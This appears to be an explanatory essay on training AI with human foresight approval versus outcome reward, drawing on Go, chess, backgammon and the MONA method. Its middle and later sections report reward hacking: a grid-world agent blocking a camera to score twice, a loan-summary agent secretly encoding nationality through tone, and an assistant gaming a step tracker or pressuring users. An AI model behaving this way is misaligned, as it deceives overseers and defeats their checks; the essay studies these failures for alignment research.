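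A player can also choose good moves using inaccurate scores. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best move and its alternatives often differed by much less. Tesauro explained that it still chose well because the positions it compared were nearly alike, so its errors were nearly the same for each and canceled out. Similarly, a human rater's errors are dangerous when they apply to only one kind of move, such as a prejudice against shoulder hits.

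Even if people judged moves as well as engines do, they could not judge nearly as many. AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. At about 200 moves a game, its search judged roughly a billion moves. A person scoring one move a minute without sleeping would need about 1,900 years to do the same. Training on human approval at this scale therefore requires a model of the rater to give most of the scores. That model will add its own mistakes, as happened when Heath replaced ideal approval with a learned model.

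No experiment separates the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of human error. In backgammon, where both networks had the same inputs, the one trained on results beat the one trained on expert choices by only 55 to 45, even though it learned from more than 600 times as many positions. The network trained on expert choices was also far weaker than the experts it copied. A network that weak loses mainly because it has failed to learn what the experts know, and the experts' own misconceptions hardly matter yet. They would start to matter once the network caught up with the experts, but no network trained on human scores in these experiments came close.

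On this evidence, nearly all of the gap between the human-taught players and the strongest programs comes from who judges the moves and how many they can judge, and little or none comes from judging each step. We don't know how much of that is due to experts mistaking good moves for bad ones, because none of these experiments had a human expert score a strong program's own moves and then trained the program on the scores.

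## How much strength is lost, in theory, when the rater errs?

Theory can separate the effect of a rater's mistakes from that of the amount of training data, which the experiments in games could not do. If training works so well that the program plays the highest-scoring move in every position, its strength depends only on the scores.

### If the scores are exactly right

Written as a formula, the action value of move a in position s under a given policy is

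Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next position in which the policy moves, and V(s′) is the average total reward the policy collects from there. In Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the action value is the chance that this policy wins after playing a. The opponent counts as part of the environment, and the results below assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same.

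Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about approval that comes from action values. In the first, the rater's approval of a move equals the value of the next position under perfect play. Adding the immediate reward gives the move's action value under perfect play, so a program that always picks the move with the highest total plays perfectly. It doesn't need to plan ahead because the total already accounts for later play.

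The theorem doesn't help anyone build a Go program, since a rater who knew these values would already be a perfect player.

### One step better than the expert

The second theorem requires only an expert, who may be far from perfect. The approval now equals the value of the next position if the expert plays the rest of the game. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained player does at least as well as the expert from every position.

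To see why, suppose the trained player chooses one move and the expert finishes the game. The trained player picks the move that gives the expert the best chances, so the result is on average at least as good as if the expert had chosen. If the trained player also chooses the next move before the expert takes over, the average result can't get worse, by the same argument. Repeating the argument up to the last move shows that the trained player, playing the whole game, does at least as well on average as the expert.

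Farquhar and colleagues call this a "1-step" improvement over the expert and imitation a "0-step" improvement. An invented position shows what the single step leaves out. The player can choose A or B, and A leads to a choice between C and D.

| Line of play | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| B | 50% |
| A, then C | 80% |
| A, then D | 40% |

The expert would follow A with D, so if the expert plays on, A is worth 40 percent and B is worth 50. A rater who scores both moves correctly by this standard trains the program to play B. If the position after A came up, the same rater would correctly score C at 80 percent and D at 40, and the program would learn to play C there. But it will never choose A, because the score for A assumes D comes next.

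Even one step can improve greatly on imitation. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Training that only counts disagreements with an expert driver treats every disagreement as equally bad. It may teach the car to drive straight off the cliff, since the expert's actions after that are easy to predict. A rough estimate of how bad the consequences of each action will be is enough to rule this out.

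The theorem guarantees only that the trained player will be no worse than the expert. If the expert always plays the move they score highest, the trained player will make the same moves and be no better. This can't happen with an imperfect expert whose scores are exact, because a player whose every move is best given how they would play afterwards is already perfect. But real experts' scores are inexact, and they normally play the move they think is best. Training on their approval can therefore beat imitation only if they judge moves better than they choose them, for example because a rater has more time or because the program shows them a move they hadn't considered.

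### What repeating the step would need

The program in the example could find A in a second round of training. After the first round it would follow A with C, so a rater who scored moves by how well this new player does after them would give A 80 percent. With exact scores, repeated rounds lead to perfect play. After the first round the program plays its last move perfectly, after the second its last two, and after at most 100 rounds all of its 100 moves. In practice far fewer rounds might be enough.

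New scores are hard to get in the second round because the rater has to predict how well a player stronger than the rater will do. Raters can no longer get the right answer by imagining how they would continue the game themselves. They could get it by watching the new player's games, but that would be outcome reward. AlphaGo Zero could repeat the improvement because it used the results of its own games to keep its value estimates up to date.

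The same limit appears in other work on learning from experts. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) states that a policy trained on an expert's values generally can't do better than one step of improvement over that expert. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) studies programs that learn from fixed recordings of another policy. It gives a guarantee for a single step of improvement if the new policy stays close to the recorded one. Its researchers knew of no similar guarantee for methods that repeat the step by estimating the new policy's value from the old recordings. A rater who has only seen people play Go would have to make a similar estimate about a superhuman program.

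A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post suggested using copies of the agent with more time to think as judges, so that the judges improve as the agent does. This could supply new scores in every round without anyone looking at results. It resembles how AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search, but without game results to correct the judge. If the agent and its judge shared a misconception that longer thought didn't remove, every round would repeat it.

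### Who plays the rest of the game?

An expert and an engine can rate a move differently and both be correct. Suppose a program that finds the right follow-up moves wins 55 percent of games after a shoulder hit, a professional who doesn't find them wins 45 percent, and either wins 50 percent after a quieter move. A professional who calls the shoulder hit a mistake is right about their own play but wrong about the program's.

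Fan Hui's first verdict on move 37 may have been of this kind. The engine analysis that later supported the move assumes superhuman play afterward, so it doesn't show what the move would have been worth to a professional playing on from there.

MONA has a form of approval for each of these two questions. If the rater imagines taking over from the agent, the scores match those in the second theorem, apart from the rater's errors. Farquhar and colleagues think this form is probably too conservative, because it requires the rater to be able to carry out the whole plan, and judging a plan is usually easier than making one and carrying it out. Their main experiments used the other form, which assumes that the agent continues.

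Scores that assume the rater takes over can also be too high. Ross and Bagnell analyze a training method in which a learner acts until a random moment, tries an action, and then hands the task to the expert to finish. The learner is trained on scores for how well the expert does from there. They prove that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps, if some policy available to the learner comes close to choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. They also describe a case where this fails. A driver can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road quickly and safely, so it always scores higher. The learner takes the narrow road because of those scores, but it can't steer well enough and eventually drives off the cliff, though it could have managed the safe road.

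A Go program would face these problems in turn as it improved. Early in training, the scores would lead it into positions that only the expert can handle, much as Tesauro's backgammon networks learned by imitation to build walls they couldn't use. Once the program was stronger than the expert, the same scores would teach it to avoid moves that only it can follow up.

Asking the rater to assume that the agent will play the rest of the game avoids both problems if the rater knows how the agent plays. General confidence in the agent isn't enough, because it raises every move's score alike. To approve of the shoulder hit, the rater has to know that the program will handle this particular position better than a person would.

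### If every score is slightly wrong

Suppose that no score differs from the true value by more than e. The program plays the move with the highest score, so that move scores at least as high as the best move. The played move's true value is at most e below its score, and the best move's true value is at most e above its score. The program therefore loses at most 2e in true value on one move.

These losses add up over a game. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, gives a version of a standard result called the performance difference lemma, which says how. Take a perfect player and the trained program. The difference between their average results is the sum, over all the moves the program makes, of what each move gives up if perfect play follows. One can see this by letting the perfect player take over from the program after 0 moves, after 1 move, after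 2 and so on. Each case differs from the one before by a single move of the program's, and the last case is the program playing alone. If each of T moves gives up at most 2e, the whole game gives up at most

2eT

If each score can be off by one percentage point, the bound over 100 moves is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2, or 200 percentage points. A player can lose at most 100 percentage points, by turning a certain win into a certain defeat, so the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points over 100 moves, every score would have to be within 0.05 percentage points of the truth, which is more precise than any human's judgment of Go.

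A similar bound holds for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. Singh and Yee showed in 1994 that the loss is then at most 2γe/(1 − γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the bound "pessimistic but finite" and notes that a 1 percent error in the values can mean up to a 198 percent error in the result, which is what the formula gives for γ = 0.99.

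Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, construct a task in which the estimates are all close to the truth but rank the actions in the wrong order. A program that relies on them loses an amount proportional to γe/(1 − γ), so the pessimism isn't just the product of a loose proof.

In an invented game, a player starts with a certain win and has to get through 100 turns. Each turn offers a safe move and a careless one, which has a 2 percent chance of losing the game immediately. With perfect play afterward, the safe move wins 100 percent of the time and the careless move 98 percent. A rater who scores both at 99 is off by only one point on each, but a program that chooses moves by those scores can't tell them apart. If it picks at random, it will win 37 percent of its games. If it always happens to pick the careless move, it will win only 13 percent.

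Most real mistakes do less damage. In a comment under the blog post, one of MONA's developers discusses an agent booking a table at a restaurant. The rater may carelessly approve a click on the menu page, but should then approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still complete the task. Go players can't take a stone back, but a wasted move does its damage only once if good moves follow. The performance difference lemma already accounts for this, since each move's value is calculated assuming perfect play afterwards.

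The 2e also assumes that the rater overrates one move and underrates the other. Equal errors in the same direction would leave the order right. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) uses comparisons between actions instead of scores, and proves that if the choice at each of H steps is within ε/H of the best one available, the whole policy is within ε of the best. Comparisons are more realistic to ask of a rater, but limiting the total loss to 10 points over 100 moves still requires each choice to be within a tenth of a point of the best.

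### Noise and shared prejudice

A worst-case bound is the same for a rater who is erratic and one who is consistently wrong about one kind of move. Suppose move A's chance of winning is two percentage points higher than move B's, and each rater's score for each move contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of five points. A rater's score for A is then two points higher than the score for B on average, with a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7.1 points. A single rater prefers A only 61 percent of the time.

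Averaging the scores of n raters divides the standard deviation by √n. With 25 raters it falls to 1.4, and A gets the higher average 92 percent of the time.

Now suppose the raters also share a prejudice that lowers their scores for A by five points, perhaps because they all learned that shoulder hits on the fifth line give away too much territory. A's average score is then three points below B's.

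| Raters | A preferred, noise only | Average loss per choice, in points | A preferred, noise and shared prejudice | Average loss per choice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.8 | 34% | 1.3 |
| 25 | 92% | 0.2 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99.8% | less than 0.01 | almost never | 2.0 |

Averaging the judgments of several raters removes their random errors but not a bias they share. A single biased rater still prefers A, the stronger move, a third of the time by chance, while a panel of 25 raters with the same bias almost never does. Adding raters with the same training therefore makes the program weaker in this position.

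Training on many scores has the same effect as using a panel. If a rater's errors are random, a network trained on thousands of similar positions will learn something close to the average score, and the errors will mostly cancel. But if the rater consistently underrates shoulder hits, the network will learn that error as a general rule and apply it in positions no rater has seen.

Random noise causes more mistakes when there are many moves to choose from, because one of the worse moves is likely to get a lucky score. If A competes with ten moves that are each two points worse, a single rater gives A the top score only 16 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of 25 raters still raises this to 66 percent.

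A prejudice reverses the choice only if it is larger than the true difference between the moves. If the raters took one point off A, a single rater would prefer A 56 percent of the time, and 25 raters together would prefer it 76 percent of the time. If A were ten points better than B, a five-point prejudice would rarely change a large panel's choice. Once averaging has removed the noise, a five-point prejudice can lose at most five points per choice, but the losses add up when it affects many choices. If following a convention loses two points in each of three positions per game, the program gives up roughly six points of winning chances and would win about 44 percent of its games against an opponent it would otherwise have matched.

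This also explains how experts can be good judges in general and still cause a program to lose some of its best moves. Averaging their ratings will remove most of their disagreements, but not the biases they all learned from the same teachers and books. A panel of experts with different styles might be more useful than a larger panel with a single style.

Some raters might be instructed to be biased. Another comment under the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposes telling raters to value steps they can understand, and to mark down a leap they can't follow even if it is correct. This instruction is reasonable for safety, since a leap that nobody can follow might hide something harmful. But in Go, raters who followed it would deduct points from every move like move 37, and adding more raters would not correct this.

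### The test with a noisy rater

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with inaccurate approval in the grid world that Heath later reused. The agent moves on a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then collect points for both.

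The MONA paper simulated a rater by computing a policy that does the task as intended and working out the value of each situation under that policy. It used these values as approval after adding random noise with an average of zero. It also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count toward the choice of an action. MONA has a horizon of one step, while ordinary reinforcement learning counts the whole episode.

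With accurate approval, the one-step agent learned the intended behavior. As the noise increased, it did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. This is probably partly because single steps differ so little in value. A step in the wrong direction loses only about 0.02 points, counting the step needed to go back, so even a little noise can hide the difference. An agent with a longer horizon can take into account the full point for getting a box into the hole, but with a long enough horizon, it also learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues report that even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any reward hacking.

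An agent given no approval at all needed a longer horizon before it could do the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent given very noisy approval.

Sun and colleagues offer a theory of why a longer horizon helps. If a program plans k steps ahead and uses the inaccurate estimate only for the final situation, its loss is at most proportional to γᵏe/(1 − γᵏ). For γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying e is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten and about 1.5 for fifty. With a longer horizon, the program relies on the estimate less often and gets more of its information from real rewards.

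A longer horizon can lead to a worse result. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses another path that looks better and earns −91.

Go and chess give no real reward until the game ends, so a moderately longer horizon would only replace the rater's opinion of a move with the rater's opinion of a later position. This helps only if the rater can see the move's value by then. In AlphaZero's game with the bishop sacrifice, a rater who counted material could not have seen it before the end. Rewarding a move for the position it leads to also gives up part of MONA's protection.

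The noise in the grid world was as likely to raise a good action's score as to lower it, and it wasn't designed to single out any one kind of action. The test therefore covers raters who err at random but not raters with a consistent bias. It would have been closer to the problem with move 37 if the approval had always marked down a particular kind of action, such as taking the shortest route to the hole.

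Two other experiments by Farquhar and colleagues did use approval with a consistent flaw. In the programming task, the rater checked whether the agent's tests were correct but not how much they covered, and the agent trained with MONA still wrote better programs than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But a rater who ignores coverage doesn't push the agent away from writing good tests, the way a prejudice against them would.

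In the other task, the agent summarized loan applications and was supposed to lose points for mentioning the applicant's nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign, so that mentioning it earned points. The agent, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, still didn't mention nationality openly. The researchers think this is because the model was already disinclined to do so before training and so rarely tried it. A wrong score has little effect on an action the agent rarely takes, whether the score is too high or too low. Likewise, a rater's prejudice against shoulder hits wouldn't further weaken a program that had learned from human games and almost never tried them, because it would be missing those moves anyway.

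Heath's follow-up also tested deliberately misspecified approval, but only with simple distortions. None of the agents with imperfect approval went back to strong reward hacking. Heath warns that this may mean little, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath also lists correlated errors among the conditions that still need testing.

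## Can experts recognise a good move that they would never have played?

Foresight approval requires less of people than playing does, because the program finds the move and the rater only has to recognise that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they let the rater assume that the agent will carry out the rest of a plan, but they did not test it on people.

An expert might approve of a strange move on sight, after someone explains it, or only after it has won the game. The first two kinds of approval can serve as foresight, but the third is hindsight, and a program trained on it is learning from outcome reward. Much of the praise for famous computer moves, including Fan Hui's account of move 37, came only after the win.

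### How much easier is judging than finding?

Few moves in Go or chess are as easy to check as a finished sudoku, which anyone can verify in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Someone who is shown the first move of a forced checkmate still has to find an answer to every defense, which can take nearly as much calculation as finding the move. A quiet move has no proof to check, so the rater has to imagine the position ten or twenty moves later and decide who is better. An expert who is bad at judging such positions will be bad at judging the move.

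There is also a limit to how much easier it can be to judge a move than to find it, because an expert who could score any move correctly could find the best one by scoring them all. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so at one minute per move this would take about half an hour in chess and four hours in Go.

Experts look at a few candidate moves and ignore the rest, so they can miss a good move either because they never considered it or because they considered it and rejected it. Showing them the move helps only if they had never considered it.

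### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, its activations. From a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and considers others worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v such that

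v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

z⁺(t) is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is those after t moves of a worse one. They chose the list that satisfies the inequality and whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. The resulting list picks out something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its preferred plan. They call this a concept, although it has no name or description in words. They also reversed the inequality to find things that the plan avoids.

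The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

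| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right if the other numbers are, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than it looks. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

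It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues found that the weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced do so anyway. A player who had learned only that the answer is usually counterintuitive would score better on the second set, but a rater who had learned the same lesson would approve counterintuitive moves whether or not they were good.

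The puzzles were unusually hard because they came from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The 25 percent score before studying therefore doesn't show how often grandmasters miss the best move in ordinary games.

The main limitation of the scores as evidence about foresight approval is that they measure how well the grandmasters found moves. Nobody asked the grandmasters to rate AlphaZero's move against a plausible alternative, as a MONA rater would have to. The evidence about recognition is in their written comments.

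### Moves they considered and rejected

A longer preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, though it gives no count. Had they been rating moves, they would presumably have scored AlphaZero's too low in these cases. The researchers suspect that players fall back on familiar strategies even after learning a new one.

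In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, pushed a pawn to a4 instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster rejected the push because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line included the same reply, but it evaluated the rook as misplaced there and kept advancing the pawn to weaken Black's pawns. Showing the grandmaster the move would not have helped, because the grandmaster had foreseen the right reply but misjudged the position after it.

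The same grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle on this concept but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. Missing part of the plan is acceptable in a rater, since training uses only the score.

The grandmasters were more favorable once they had seen AlphaZero's lines:

| AlphaZero's move | What the grandmaster had wanted | Comment after seeing the lines |
|---|---|---|
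| Bishop to g5, to provoke a weakening pawn move | Bishop to e3, a natural developing move | AlphaZero's move was "clever" |
| A quiet pawn move to f3 | A bishop sacrifice that leads only to a draw | The sacrifice was "too emotional" |
| Queen to a1, keeping the queens on the board | Not reported | Would have feared Black's attack, but AlphaZero had a tactical answer |
| Pawn to g4, forcing a draw | To keep trying to win | "Practically definitely a wrong move" |

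The objection to the draw is reasonable. Any move by Black led to a draw with best play, so AlphaZero had no basis for choosing between them. The grandmaster explained that other moves carried no risk and would have given a human opponent chances to make a mistake. A rater is right to mark this move down if the program is going to play people.

The favorable comments are harder to interpret because the grandmasters knew that the moves came from a much stronger player, which makes it easy to find merit in them. Researchers could check this by including some inferior moves, with equally long lines of analysis, and seeing whether grandmasters called those clever too.

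### Advice from liars

AlphaZero's search produced those lines to choose a move, and its training never rewarded it for persuading anyone. An agent trained on approval would get more reward by persuading its rater, truthfully or not. *Deception Chess*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, tested what happens when some explanations are lies.

In the first game, Alex, a weak player, played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser, Zane, who organized the game, was honest, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. Very roughly, Alex was rated 800 to 900 and the best advisers 1500 to 1600, a gap large enough for the stronger player to win nearly every game. All four discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half hours.

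Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves his advisers suggested instead of working out who was lying, and said that this was much easier than finding moves himself. The advisers proposed many moves that he recognized as good but would not otherwise have considered. This is the clearest testimony in these sources that judging moves is easier than finding them, though it comes from a weak player.

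Alex was worse at judging the advisers. After the game he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later, but never got the chance because the opposing program played so badly.

At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on d5, and one of the two liars seemed to agree. The other liar, whom Alex came to trust, argued against it with a made-up claim that Black could trap the queen, so Alex played something safer. Engine analysis later showed that Black really could have trapped the queen, which means the liar had accidentally talked Alex out of a mistake.

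At move 30, Zane suggested a pawn push that gave up material for a simple winning endgame. The others were suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex played a different move. Zane wondered afterward whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting correct moves that look suspicious. A program trained on approval would learn to avoid suggesting them. Raters who have reason to fear deception may mark down moves like move 37 even more heavily, because the moves look like tricks as well as mistakes.

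A second game went worse. The player was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, and all three advisers were rated about 1900. At move 22 one of the liars suggested capturing a rook, which would lose the queen. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook immediately. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. The honest one struggled to show that his were the ones that applied.

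The organizer held only these two games, and the opponents were weak programs. The player could also see which earlier suggestions had turned out badly, which gave him some hindsight. Still, the games suggest that an explanation helps most when the listener can follow and check the variations. A grandmaster can do this with many of AlphaZero's lines, but a beginner can't and has to decide whom to believe.

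### How professional Go changed after 2016

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas only briefly. Professional Go players have worked with engines for years, and researchers have measured how their play changed.

Leela, the first program of AlphaGo's kind that any player could use, came out in February 2017. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, in games from 2015 to 2019, with the moves that a strong program rated best. Before Leela's release, a professional's move gave a chance of winning that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's choice. Afterward the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Players also made fewer errors that lowered their chance of winning by ten points or more, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by four to seven points. Younger players improved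 more than older ones.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They too found that decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, and they linked the improvement to moves nobody had played before. According to *AI makes humans better*, a press report reposted on the forum Life in 19x19, 62 percent of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent in 2018.

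The best evidence that the new programs caused the improvement comes from Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to them. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Some of the improvement may be memorization. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points out that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, which suggests copying. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game. They attribute this to the greater uncertainty there, but openings are also the easiest part to memorize because the same positions recur. A player who has memorized an engine's opening gets a perfect grade from a similar engine even without understanding the moves. Memorized openings are less likely to explain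 why players' worst mistakes have become smaller, if those mistakes happen mostly in later fighting.

These results concern the moves people choose, so they don't directly show how well the same people would rate an engine's moves. They do show that professionals can learn to play moves they would once have rejected. The remaining loss is about 1.7 points per move, far above the 0.1 that would keep a whole game's loss to ten points. Raters would have to be much better at judging moves than at choosing them to come close to 0.1.

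### Can a rater learn from results?

Professionals who now accept unusual shoulder hits learned to do so from programs that were trained on wins and losses. Their approval still counts as foresight, because Farquhar and colleagues exclude only approval based on the observed consequences of the agent's own action. A rule that also excluded lessons from earlier games would disqualify every expert, since all Go expertise comes partly from those games.

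It is less clear what to call the approval if the rater keeps learning from the program's games during training. Suppose the rater first gives a certain shoulder hit a 45 percent chance of winning. The program tries it occasionally anyway and wins more often than the rater expected. After a few hundred games, the rater scores the same move at 55 percent. The program has then learned from the results to play the move, because they changed the rater's estimate, even though the rater gave every score before the game ended and training never passed a reward back from one move to an earlier one.

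In Go, it helps for raters to learn from outcomes, because this can remove a prejudice that adding raters with the same training would only reinforce. But where the outcome measure is flawed, raters could also learn to approve of exploits that score well. It would help if they changed their minds only once they understood why a move works, though they would then be slow to accept moves that nobody can explain, including some of the best ones.

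A rater can also approve of an exploit without seeing any results. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a rater who asks a prediction market how well an agent's action will turn out. If the traders notice that the agent has found a way to cheat, they will correctly predict a high reward, and the rater will unknowingly approve the cheating. So approval has to come before the outcome and also reflect what the rater wants, which may differ from what the task will reward.

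Hindsight has some advantages for safety. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to counter flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome before they score an answer. A rater who sees where bad advice would lead is less likely to reward it for being pleasant. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to handle flattery by other means, because their own experiment showed what can go wrong when simulated outcomes determine approval.

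### Playing on with a frozen model

That experiment used the loan task, in which a language model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the applications so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The model could therefore score much higher by secretly encoding nationality in the rewritten text.

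Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did this through the tone of their summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, which in this data meant the loan should be approved, the agent described the finances favorably. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the agent warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned nationality. The agent trained with MONA and approval from a language model that rated the summary itself didn't learn to use tone this way.

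Farquhar and colleagues then kept MONA's one-step training but changed where the approval came from. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary again, even though this setup looks safe because the agent can't arrange anything with its future self. The researchers checked this by switching the nationalities in test applications, and found that the decisions depended on them.

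A gloomy summary makes almost any reader less willing to lend, so the agent could influence the frozen model even though that model had never learned a secret code. The agent only had to learn which applicants to describe gloomily. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem if a person, rather than a frozen model, finishes the task in a simulator, since an agent can nudge a person toward completing an exploit that the person never notices.

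Giving raters an engine to search with is one possible remedy for poor recognition, but it has limits. A Go rater who let a frozen engine play out the game after move 37 would probably have approved of the move, and Go's rules leave little to exploit. Even in Go, though, a program could learn to steer toward positions that the frozen engine misplays, such as the rings of stones that KataGo fails to defend. If the engine also played the opponent's side, it would fail to defend such a ring, and the rater would strongly approve of the bad move that set it up.

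The lines that Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters were also a kind of simulated outcome, since they showed AlphaZero's predicted continuation of the game. But the grandmasters could still disagree, as one did about the forced draw. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the frozen model's decision automatically set the approval, and nobody asked whether the summary was fair.

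## Does the lesson carry over to tasks where success is not defined by rules?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the lesson of Go holds for most other work. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton developed the temporal difference learning used in TD-Gammon. Farquhar and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. They disagree with Silver and Sutton about what a high score means when rules don't define success.

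### The ceiling on human prejudgment

Silver and Sutton say that developers usually train language models on human prejudgment, which is another name for foresight approval. An expert rates an action, such as a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment, before anyone knows what it will lead to. Silver and Sutton think this usually limits how well the agent can perform, because it can't discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength.

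A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and says how it tasted is reporting an outcome, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts the taste is giving foresight approval. Silver and Sutton expect training on the eater's report to produce a better baking assistant. They object only to human judgment made before the outcome is known.

They also imagine an agent trained to reason like the people of 1,000 years ago, which might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago, which would have used Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, but an agent that only copies human thought would keep the one it was trained on. However, raters can learn from experiments too, as Go professionals did from the programs' games.

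Silver and Sutton first write that agents trained on human judgments can't discover what raters underappreciate, which is close to true by definition. They later write that these agents can't go beyond existing human knowledge. That claim is too strong, because a rater can approve a move that nobody has played. The limit is what people can recognize, which may be much more than they can find themselves.

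### A discovery or an exploit?

Farquhar and colleagues worry that when the score is flawed, a baffling strategy may be an exploit instead of a discovery. They think whether such strategies are worth giving up depends on how much good or harm they could do and how likely training is to find each kind.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 strategies people can't follow, one is a real discovery and five exploit a flaw in the score, and that all six get top marks. A program that learns from the score is five times as likely to end up with an exploit as with a discovery. If a discovery gains 10 points and an exploit loses 1, the average result is a gain of about 0.8 points. If an exploit loses 10, the average is a loss of about 6.7. A rater who rejects every strategy they can't follow gets zero in both cases. Go has no exploits, so rejecting those strategies can only mean missing discoveries.

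Nobody knows the real numbers for any important task. Farquhar and colleagues expect them to get worse as agents become more capable, while Silver and Sutton expect people to keep correcting the reward. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward based on what the user wants, and changes how it combines them when users are unhappy. Under this scheme, if a program that makes paperclips began to alarm people, their reaction would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee good behavior, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

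Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, doubts that this repair would work in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). A fitness assistant rewarded for the steps recorded by a wearable tracker can score well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also includes the user's feedback, the assistant can pressure the user into rating it highly. Adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help if every mixture can be exploited.

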